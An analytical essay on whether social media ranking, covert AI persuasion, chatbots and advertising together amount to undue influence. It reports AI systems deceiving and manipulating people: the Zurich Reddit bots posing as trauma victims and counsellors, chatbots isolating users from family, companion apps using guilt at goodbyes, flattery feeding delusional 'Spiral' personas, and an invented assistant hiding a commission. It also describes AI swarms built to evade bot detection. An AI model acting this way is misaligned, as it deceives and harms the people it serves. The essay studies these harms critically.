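During the 2020 US election, academics ran several experiments with Meta's cooperation. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes one in which some Facebook and Instagram users got posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another, which reduced the content 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This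 had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including belief in false claims.

These experiments changed the feeds of people already used to the algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and the default algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The table compares people who had to switch feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

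| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched it on ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who kept the chronological feed, which makes the average switcher more conservative than about 55% of that group. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

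The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, whose posts made up 11.3% of the feed instead of 26.7%. It also favoured conservative posts. Some users began to follow the conservative activists they came across, and such accounts stay in a user's feed after she turns the algorithm off. However, only about a quarter of users had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

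In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed X's feed without the company's help. They had 1,256 users install a browser extension, and a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that feelings towards the other party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), rose by 2.1 degrees when users saw fewer of these posts and fell by 2.5 when they saw more.

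The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American political parties. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a feed can change people's feelings without their realising it. But the experiment measured the effect of hostile posts, and the effect of X's own ranking may be larger or smaller.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings, most of them designed to reduce hostility, on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. News knowledge, well-being and support for partisan violence did not change. The extension that re-ranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones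 still showed the normal feeds. Even so, months of altered ranking did not produce a bigger change than Piccardi and colleagues found in a week, which is some evidence that a feed's small effects do not simply add up.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between Meta's platforms and X is explained by whether the change was adding or removing the algorithm. If an algorithm has already led someone to new accounts, removing it may not reveal the effect it had.

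The researchers also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility between parties, just as the Meta researchers had, but they did find a change in opinion on current events, which is probably less settled than party loyalty. About half the posts they collected from X were political, whereas political information and news made up only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to make people hostile, while a chronological feed changes everything at once, so some of its effects may cancel out.

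None of these experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may also affect what people write, by rewarding divisive posts with a larger audience. A user who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what gets attention. The experiments could therefore miss much of ranking's effect on society, but this does not show that the effect is large.

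### From troll farms to AI accounts

The best-known astroturfing campaign seems to have persuaded hardly anyone. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm, ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout would miss.

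Simple automated attention also has little effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards from either an account that looked human or one that identified itself as a bot. The awards did not make people post more. People posted slightly less when the bot said the award came from a lottery, but this could be due to chance because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them.

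Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert AI persuasion in conversations on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran accounts that posted comments written by language models, without telling anyone.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Models wrote 16 replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. Some replies were based only on the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. A third set, in the forum's style, came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The personalised replies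 won deltas 18% of the time, those based only on the post 17%, and those in the forum's style 9%. Human comments won them about 3% of the time.

That 3% includes hurried comments from anyone who happened to reply, so a fairer comparison is with the forum's most successful debaters. The personalised replies still did better than 98% of them. The result calls for caution, though. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but left out more than half because the posts were later deleted. A delta may mean only that the author conceded a point, and nobody checked whether views stayed changed. Everyone on the forum had also asked for counterarguments, which few people do before reading about an election.

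### The fallout from the Zurich experiment

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

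According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The article also printed the instructions for the model that profiled users, which included the false claim that the users had given informed consent. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

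*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. A language model has no life to draw on, so these appeals were false. They made the accounts seem more authoritative, and readers had no way to tell that they were false. But the analysis doesn't show that the false identities caused the persuasion. In other experiments, chatbots that claimed no such experience also out-argued people.

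### Capability and measured effect

Schroeder and colleagues are concerned about a more ambitious operation, the malicious AI swarm. This is a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied styles, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Older botnets could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could avoid this pattern and create what Schroeder and colleagues call "synthetic consensus", in which many seemingly unconnected people in different communities appear to have come to the same view.

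Most of the parts needed for an AI swarm exist. Models can write persuasive comments, and the Zurich team reported that no user had voiced suspicion that AI wrote its comments. But Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional, and nobody has measured a swarm changing public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities as still "emerging rather than entrenched" in October 2026. It calls a mix of AI and human operators the most plausible near-term threat, because people supply local knowledge and credibility.

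A swarm could influence people without arguing, by making a view look popular. The Zurich results don't show how well this would work, because each AI comment there had to win an argument. Making a view look popular might sway people more or less than a good argument does.

### The argument that social media already exerts undue influence

The Consilience Project does not treat undue influence as a mere comparison. It argues that under certain conditions social media really does exert it.

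The argument starts from the premise that undue influence is the legal name for mind control, and that Lifton's eight criteria and Singer's six conditions can identify it. But a court considers one person's decision, how the influencer behaved and, in California, whether the result was unfair. Someone could spend years in an environment that meets most of Lifton's criteria without making a decision that a judge would cancel.

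The Consilience Project also assumes that the methods on these lists work, although the evidence from prison camps is much stronger for compliance than for lasting changes of belief. Its history is also careless. It says that Lifton interviewed victims of China's Cultural Revolution, which began five years after his book came out. It also says that the Americans who refused to go home after the Korean War stayed in North Korea, but they went to China. One of its main examples of mass mind control, a series of hypnotic broadcasts on Soviet television in 1989, failed by the Project's own account.

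Social media users can put the phone down or open another site, whereas Schein's prisoners could not get away from their cellmates. This limits the comparison between a phone and a prison's walls, but some of the pressures are similar. People carry their phones everywhere, platforms track what they do, and likes reward them for repeating their group's slogans, much as cellmates rewarded the right phrases. Fear of losing friends online can also keep people quiet.

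Control of information is the weakest part of the case. The Consilience Project holds that several competing parties can exert undue influence on a heavy user at once. In the prisons Lifton studied, one authority shut out all the others, so a feed full of rival propagandists is closer to the opposite. The Consilience Project partly answers this by describing "algorithmic radicalization", in which recommendations draw someone into a single stream of propaganda and hide everything else. That may happen to some people, but Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of such bubbles.

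The argument ends with people who join protests or riots. Most would say they acted freely, but The Consilience Project replies that their history of screen use made their actions statistically likely. However, predicting an action does not require controlling it, just as an insurer can predict that young drivers will have more crashes without causing them. Average shifts of two degrees or five percentage points are also far too small to show that people's ideas are "no longer their own".

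The Consilience Project makes a better case for manipulation. It argues that a nudge becomes coercive when the change in behaviour matters more than the accuracy of the information. "Coercive" is the wrong word, because nobody has made a threat. But the test is close to asking whether an influence would work as well if the claims were false. Ranking by predicted engagement does badly on that test, since a false post that attracts replies can score as well as a true one.

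### Spiralism

In 2025 Reddit users began posting mystical texts written with chatbots. Adele Lopez went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She named the characters behind the texts "Spiral Personas", because they claimed to be sentient and constantly returned to a quasi-religious idea of "the Spiral". She also offered to archive the personas of users who recognised the relationship was unhealthy but still cared about the character.

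TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports that Lopez found cases on Reddit, LinkedIn and three other platforms, and estimated that there were roughly 10,000 at one time during 2025, though the number is uncertain. That would be one case for every 80,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week that autumn. TechRepublic treats the research group CivAI as a second source, but CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same search in nearly the same words as Lopez, so the two accounts should count as one.

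Nobody appears to have designed the doctrine. According to TechRepublic, The Verge traced it mainly to long personal conversations in which users asked chatbots about their identity or consciousness. These conversations drifted towards mysticism and AI rights, and some chatbots asked users to spread the message. Most cases seem to have started with GPT-4o. OpenAI's training made the model agreeable, but there is no sign that the company intended to create a religion.

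Users spread the personas more deliberately, by sharing "seeds" and "spores", pieces of text meant to start a similar persona in someone else's chatbot or revive an old one. A real person was behind each account and had chosen to post. But because many accounts were posting similar machine-written text, this would look like astroturfing from outside, and software that looks for coordinated accounts might well flag it. Most of the posts seem to have drawn little response, so there is not much evidence that ranking helped the movement.

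*Persona Parasitology* examines what Lopez's comparison with parasites would predict. The comparison describes how the texts spread, but it makes the users sound like passive hosts. Many may have acted out of understandable kindness, mistakenly believing that they were helping a fellow being in danger. If a chatbot's flattery produced that belief, the influence was still manipulative in effect, however sincere the user was.

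### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Some missed a tool that suited their work, while others wrote as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because free users could not choose it, but it also suggests that a hashtag can make a small group look large.

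The attachment was partly engineered, since OpenAI had trained the model to please people. The campaign itself looks spontaneous, because it opposed the company's plans and its supporters were real customers asking for something they valued. An opinion post written with AI assistance, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, claims that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's words. That would make it harder to distinguish a user's protest from a chatbot's, but the post is weak evidence for such a serious charge. A protest can also still be the user's own when a chatbot words it, as with a complaint to a landlord that a tenant asks a chatbot to draft.

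OpenAI's response created a transaction, because anyone who wanted GPT-4o back had to pay for a subscription. A court would probably see this as a customer buying a product he liked. It might examine the purchase more closely if the buyer were an isolated man who believed he was paying to keep a friend alive, particularly if the chatbot had encouraged that belief.

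## Testing the combined claim

The claim that chatbots, promotion and social media together exert undue influence is easiest to test as an argument with separate premises, because evidence for one premise often has no bearing on the others:

1. The user is vulnerable.
2. The chatbot has apparent authority over the user.
3. The tactics go beyond ordinary persuasion.
4. The result is unfair to the user.
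5. The influence overcame the user's will.
6. The chatbot, the promotion and the social media activity act together.

If all six premises are true of a particular person, the three channels have together exerted undue influence on them. Premises 1 to 4 follow the factors in California's statute, and premise 5 is the finding a court must reach after weighing those factors. A court would not need premise 6, because a carer can exert undue influence alone, but without it the argument is only about chatbots.

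### Vulnerability and apparent authority

A claimant could show vulnerability with medical records, or with evidence that he was grieving or confused, or had nobody else to talk to. He would also want to show that the company knew or should have known about it. A company with a billion users can object that, unlike a neighbour who sees someone every day, it can't tell which users are ill or lonely. But OpenAI's advertising rules keep ads out of conversations that show grief, loneliness or emotional dependence, and the company can't apply those rules without software that looks for such signs. A company with that software would struggle to argue that it had no means of knowing. This applies only to users whose messages reveal their condition, and the software may miss many of them.

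Apparent authority depends on whether the user deferred to the chatbot about the decision in dispute, and whether the company encouraged this. For example, a programmer who trusts a chatbot to write code does not necessarily trust it with decisions about his pension. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that digital platforms never fitted the role of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must act in another person's interest, because users did not hand over decisions to them or become vulnerable by trusting them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages that kind of trust. Premise 2 is therefore much easier to establish for a chatbot than for a feed or an advertisement.

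In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, knowing that the chatbot was a machine did not protect people from being persuaded. Nearly all participants knew this, but their support for a policy still rose by 12.6 points when the chatbot had no AI label and by 13.1 points when it had one. The result weakens one reply companies can make, that users know they are talking to a machine. However, being persuaded by an argument is not the same as deferring to whoever makes it.

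A lawsuit against OpenAI gives a clearer example of deference, if its allegations are true. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, asked ChatGPT in 2024 about numbness in his thigh, and it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By the following year it was writing him treatment plans without that advice. It allegedly told him that his dizzy spells wouldn't be serious until he had at least eight more, and to rest in his recliner. In July 2025 he nearly died of blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused.

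### Tactics and the result

A transcript can show whether a chatbot used guilt, false urgency or hostility towards the user's family, and the company's instructions and training records may show why. But chatbots seem to out-argue people mainly by supplying more information, which is a problem for premise 3 because honest persuaders do the same.

That explanation comes from experiments on political arguments, and it doesn't cover everything chatbots do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 37.4% of replies to users' goodbyes on five companion apps were manipulative. A sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, sent no manipulative replies, so a company can build a companion app that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye.

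Even the political arguments may depend partly on concealment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, some participants saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The card also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which would make many people suspicious of even sound arguments. The result suggests that hiding the purpose made the chatbot more persuasive, but not that all of its influence was manipulation.

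To show that the result was unfair, a claimant would compare what she gave with what she received and with what she had meant to do before. This is fairly easy when she has lost money. But critics of chatbots and social media mostly complain about changed opinions, and a judge cannot put a value on an opinion. This difficulty defeats claims about whole populations but not those of some individuals, because California's definition also covers people whom excessive persuasion leads to refrain from acting. Staying away from a hospital can do a person more harm than making most gifts. Winters says that he lost his career, his ministry and his home, but there is no transaction for a court to cancel.

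### The user's will

Premise 5 has the least evidence. A judge would want to know what the person had planned beforehand, whether he talked the decision over with anyone independent, and what he did once the influence stopped. Suppose a man had always meant to leave his house to his children, gave it away after months of daily conversations with a chatbot, and wanted it back after two weeks without his phone. That history would be useful evidence, but research on chatbots rarely collects anything like it, and the experiments mostly measure how much opinions change on average.

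The *Odorizzi* judges thought undue influence overcomes the will without convincing the judgment. This is a problem for the argument because a user in a delusional spiral is thoroughly convinced, so by their definition he has acted freely, even though he has made a terrible mistake.

The English cases suggest a way to resolve this. Miss Allcard sincerely believed in her vows, but the judges still presumed undue influence because she gave her property away under a rule that kept her from outside advice. Sincere belief does not settle the question if the influencer also kept the person from anyone who might have challenged that belief. This reasoning helps a user whose chatbot talked him out of consulting his family much more than it helps one who could have asked anybody but did not want to.

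Premise 6 could be true because one party runs all three channels as a single campaign, which contracts and payment records might show. It could also be true because separate parties happen to push the same person in the same direction, and only an experiment could show how much difference that makes. For most people, the content of the three channels is mostly unrelated, such as arguments in a feed, ads for shoes and a chatbot's help with a spreadsheet. It is plausible that the channels can still work together without a shared message, but nobody has measured this. For example, alarming posts might leave someone anxious, and she might then turn to a chatbot for comfort.

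### Five invented cases

The premises are easier to judge when applied to particular people:

- Owen, a programmer, uses a chatbot for nine hours a day at work. He has a partner and friends, and he tests the chatbot's code before using it.
- Maria lives alone and talks to a companion app every evening. When she says goodnight, the companion says it will miss her and offers a paid upgrade. She has spent $240 in a year.
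- Paul believes that he and his chatbot have discovered a new source of energy. The chatbot tells him that his sister is jealous and that he needn't answer her calls. He stops seeing her and pays a patent firm $30,000.
- Aisha, a voter, sees ads attacking a candidate, then reads similar posts from what seem to be dozens of neighbours, then gets the same message from a chatbot. One campaign has secretly arranged all of it. She changes her vote.
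- Ruth is 83 and has memory problems. An AI assistant pays her bills and reads her letters to her. It recommends an $85,000 annuity, an investment that pays a regular income, and completes the purchase the same evening. It does not mention that the company behind the assistant earns a commission. The annuity pays much less than others she could have bought.

The table applies California's four factors to each case, followed by the main conditions from theories of coercive persuasion.

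| | Owen | Maria | Paul | Aisha | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Apparent authority | High, but only on code | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |
| Tactics | Ordinary | Guilt, bad timing | Flattery, isolation | Fake people, hidden sponsor | Haste, secrecy |
| Unfair result | No | Slight | Severe | Hard to define | Clear |
| Control of surroundings and information | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
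| Isolation from outside support | No | Yes, but not caused by the app | Yes | No | No |
| Dependence | Only for work | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closed system of explanation | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Attack on the old identity | No | No | No | No | No |
| Is it undue influence? | No | Unlikely | Possibly, with little to cancel | No | Probably |
| Is it coercive persuasion? | No | No | In part | No | No |

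Owen probably spends more time with a chatbot than anyone else in the table, but he has the weakest claim of undue influence. If his employer cancelled the service, he would work more slowly for a while, but nobody has taken advantage of him.

Maria's companion manipulates her, but the evidence suggests that such tactics mostly delay people. In one experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, they stayed another 16 seconds if it wished them well, 42 if it begged them not to go, and 98 if it said it had one more thing to tell them. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of these manipulative messages, and about 75% repeated that they were leaving.

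Maria has known her companion for a year, so its pleas may affect her more than they affected strangers. But $240 is about what many people pay for television, and she gets something for it. Her case would be much stronger if she had spent $9,000 and fallen behind on her rent. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, some people who sue over chatbots also claim unjust enrichment, meaning that the company kept money it should have returned. That claim might suit her better than undue influence.

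Paul comes closest to the people Lifton and Schein described. He has lost touch with the person most likely to disagree with him, and the chatbot has given him a reason to dismiss whatever she says. Several lawsuits contain similar allegations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine accused ChatGPT of systematically isolating him from his loved ones. Futurism's *Bad Influence* describes another suit, in which worried parents asked for a welfare check on their son, who hadn't left home for days. According to the suit, ChatGPT called the check "violating" and encouraged him not to answer their calls.

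OpenAI told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, for *Misaligned* (2026), that it has kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards real-world support. Character.AI has settled with families who sued it over alleged injuries to minors, so no jury will judge the evidence in those suits.

Even if a judge accepts all this, Paul would have a problem getting his money back, because he paid the patent firm rather than the chatbot company. English courts can cancel a transaction with someone other than the influencer, such as the bank in the cases about husbands' debts, but only if that party had reason to suspect something was wrong. An excited letter about free energy may have given the patent firm such a reason, though it probably gets many similar letters.

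Aisha encountered all three channels, and the campaign manipulated her by inventing neighbours and hiding who was paying. But a court can't cancel her vote, and she has lost nothing it could return. The harm is to the election, so election law is better suited to deal with it. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* considers a similar scenario, in which an AI companion gradually moves a user towards more intolerant political views, and finds significant gaps in the law.

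It may also be difficult to get voters like Aisha to talk to a campaign's chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The ads that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 59% of those who opened one still wrote nothing. A campaign would have more success if it could influence a chatbot that voters already use.

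Ruth has the best claim. Her assistant proposed the purchase, hurried it and kept the commission secret, and California's statute mentions these tactics or ones much like them. She relied on the assistant for her finances, and the company profited. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests she might not have noticed the sales pitch even with a perfect memory, since only 22.3% of the people their chatbot openly tried to persuade reported any bias. If the assistant had disclosed the commission, waited a week and asked her daughter to check the terms, Ruth could have bought the same annuity with much less reason to complain.

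Ruth took bad advice from a chatbot she trusted. Her beliefs and identity did not change, so her case does not require brainwashing. It also does not require fake accounts or an engineered feed. The most convincing case of undue influence therefore involves only a chatbot and a hidden commission. Aisha has no claim, even though she encounters the full combination of channels.

### Objections to the argument as a whole

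Schein's explanation depends on prisoners being unable to leave, and chatbot users are not confined. This is a good reason to reject comparisons with Chinese prisons, but it does not rule out undue influence, because courts treat freedom to leave as only part of the evidence about whether a decision was someone's own. Miss Allcard, for example, was able to leave the sisterhood and eventually did.

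Another objection is that users start these conversations and supply the ideas, but some users deny this. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small who used ChatGPT for her writing projects and was soon talking to it for more than ten hours a day. She believes in past lives but says she never asked for stories about her own. She also says that she repeatedly asked whether what it told her was real, and that it never retracted its claims.

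A language model can pick up hints that a user doesn't remember giving, so Small may be wrong about where the story came from. Her questions matter more, because they gave the chatbot a chance to correct her. Who had the idea first also matters little in law, since Pritler himself suggested the gift to his neighbour. The objection is stronger against the comparison with brainwashing, because a belief that someone brings to a conversation is already partly theirs.

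The objection about coordination is more damaging, because undue influence needs an influencer. The Consilience Project accepts that social media usually produces the signs of brainwashing without any central authority or plan. *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) notes that AI systems pursue purposes defined by humans. A claimant would therefore have to identify whose purpose the influence served, and an advertiser, a bot operator and a chatbot company may have unrelated purposes.

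Suppose salesmen from three rival firms call on the same elderly man one afternoon. He is exhausted when the last one arrives, and he signs. The firms are still separate influences, but the last salesman may have exploited the man's visible exhaustion. A court could similarly treat a frightening social media feed as part of what made someone vulnerable to a chatbot, even though the two companies didn't act together.

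One company can also own all three channels. Meta runs social media feeds, sells the ads in them, and created Big sis Billie, the chatbot in the case Browning describes. Owning all three would make coordination easier, but a claimant would still have to prove that the company used them toward the same goal.

The last general objection is that the argument would also condemn schools, churches and television. This objection works well against checklists such as the BITE model, which Bitter Winter's *The Truth Please About Steven Hassan* also criticises as too broad. A school controls children's time, surroundings and information far more than a phone does, and the children can't leave.

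The legal test avoids this problem because it examines one decision at a time. Judges have returned gifts made under religious influence to the givers without condemning religion. Similarly, a headmaster who persuaded an orphaned pupil to sign over her inheritance could face a claim, but a school would not face one for teaching arithmetic.

Television is a harder comparison, because advertisers used it to reach lonely people for decades. The Consilience Project replies that viewers had to be near a set, could watch only what broadcasters had scheduled, and could not use it to pressure each other. These differences give a phone more opportunities to influence someone, but they do not show how much influence it has.

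### Whether the channels add or multiply

No published study appears to have measured the separate and combined effects of a persuasive chatbot, promotion and engineered social media activity on the same people. This gap matters because the combined claim is mainly about the effect of the channels together.

Suppose 10% of people would buy a product anyway, and either a chatbot's recommendation or a set of fake reviews alone would raise this to 20%. If the effects add, 30% will buy after encountering both. If they multiply, each doubling the rate, 40% will buy. If they overlap because the same easily persuaded people respond to both, perhaps only 25% will buy.

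The best argument that the channels multiply each other's influence is that one seems to confirm another. A user may doubt a chatbot until dozens of apparent strangers agree with it. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this idea by having 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The content was the same however many agents took part. When the agents disagreed with people, a group changed people's opinions more than a single agent did. But five agents had no greater effect than three. The five also annoyed people, and more people rejected their arguments.

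Disagreement between the sources also matters. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict things such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000, with advice from panels of AIs that were each right 70% of the time. Participants relied too much on panels that largely agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. One sceptical friend might therefore considerably weaken the combined effect of several channels, as a lone dissenter weakened the majority's influence in Asch's experiments.

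People can also discount agreement if they know where it comes from. According to RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, people found a true consensus more convincing than a false one when they understood that the sources behind it had gathered evidence independently, but they didn't dismiss the false consensus entirely. Fake accounts hide the information readers need to make this distinction.

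The channels may also interfere with each other. An advertisement that names a campaign could alert people to what the campaign's chatbot is trying to do, and in the disclosure experiment, knowing a chatbot's purpose and instructions roughly halved its effect. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty about how people judge campaigns. People might resent a persuasion attempt more if it uses AI, or they might already resent it so much that AI makes little difference.

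*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) gives a small example of two features interacting. People found a chatbot that adapted to their bodily signals much more persuasive than one that didn't while the sensing was hidden, but the difference shrank after the researchers disclosed it. Because the disclosure came partway through the session, something else, such as tiredness, may have caused the change.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) separated direct persuasion from persuasion that others pass on, but in a network of AI agents instead of people. Over ten rounds, direct messages from one persuader were associated with a total shift of 0.22 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same persuader's content, passed on by other agents, was associated with a shift of only 0.015 to 0.053. Nobody knows whether people behave the same way, but if they do, a chatbot's direct arguments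 would matter far more than social media users repeating its message.

The eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closest to testing a chatbot and promotion together, but it lacks a necessary comparison group whose search results included the chatbot's successful sales pitch. The pitch might have worked nearly as well there, in which case the conversation added little, or it might have worked only because it came from a chatbot.

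### A trial of all eight combinations

A trial could avoid this gap by including every combination of channels. Three channels, each on or off, give eight groups (2 × 2 × 2), from people exposed to none of the channels to people exposed to all three.

The researchers could choose a harmless question that few people have firm views on, such as whether a town should replace a bus route with minibuses that passengers book by phone. For eight weeks, some participants would talk to a chatbot that argues for the minibuses, some would see ads for them, and some would use a test feed in which invented accounts praise them. Everyone else would get a version of the same length on another subject, so that the groups get different messages but spend the same amount of time. Participants would agree beforehand that some material might be deceptive, and the researchers would explain everything at the end.

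The table shows invented results, as average support for the minibuses on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Channels switched on | If the effects add | If the effects interact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Chatbot | 56 | 56 |
| Ads | 51 | 51 |
| Feed | 52 | 52 |
| Chatbot and ads | 57 | 57 |
| Chatbot and feed | 58 | 62 |
| Ads and feed | 53 | 53 |
| All three | 59 | 66 |

Separately, the chatbot adds 6 points to support, the ads add 1 and the feed adds 2. If the effects simply add, all three together produce 9 points, and support reaches 59. In the other column, the chatbot and the feed together produce 12 points instead of 8, so their interaction adds 4. The separate effects and that interaction would bring support to 63 with all three channels on, but it reaches 66. The full combination therefore adds 3 points beyond the effects of the single channels and pairs.

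A simpler trial that compared all three channels with none would show a difference of 16 points but not what caused it. The result would be the same if the chatbot alone produced all 16 points and the other channels had no effect.

The trial would need a great many participants, which may be one reason nobody has run it. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 350 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average chatbot effect of 6 points at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the same chance, they would need about 3,100 to detect a 4-point interaction between two channels, and about 22,000 to detect the extra 3 points from the full combination.

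That is large but possible. In *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, Gerber and Green (2000) tested three ways of encouraging turnout among about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut.

Average support for minibuses would show whether the channels reinforce each other, but not whether they overcame anyone's will. The researchers could test that somewhat better by adding a real decision, such as whether to give £20 to the minibus campaign. They would record beforehand what each person planned to do with the money, and let people change their minds after learning how the trial had tried to influence them. Cases where someone planned to keep the money, gave it away and then wanted it back would be more relevant to undue influence than a shift in average support.

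An ethics committee would probably exclude isolated or seriously ill people, who matter most to the claim. A safer trial could recruit people who already use all three channels heavily and randomly assign them to take a break from their chatbot, block ads or change to a chronological feed, again in all eight combinations. If making all three changes helped people more than we would expect from the effects of each change alone, that would be good evidence that the channels reinforce each other. Finding no benefit would be harder to interpret, because on X, switching off the algorithm did not undo the effects of having switched it on.
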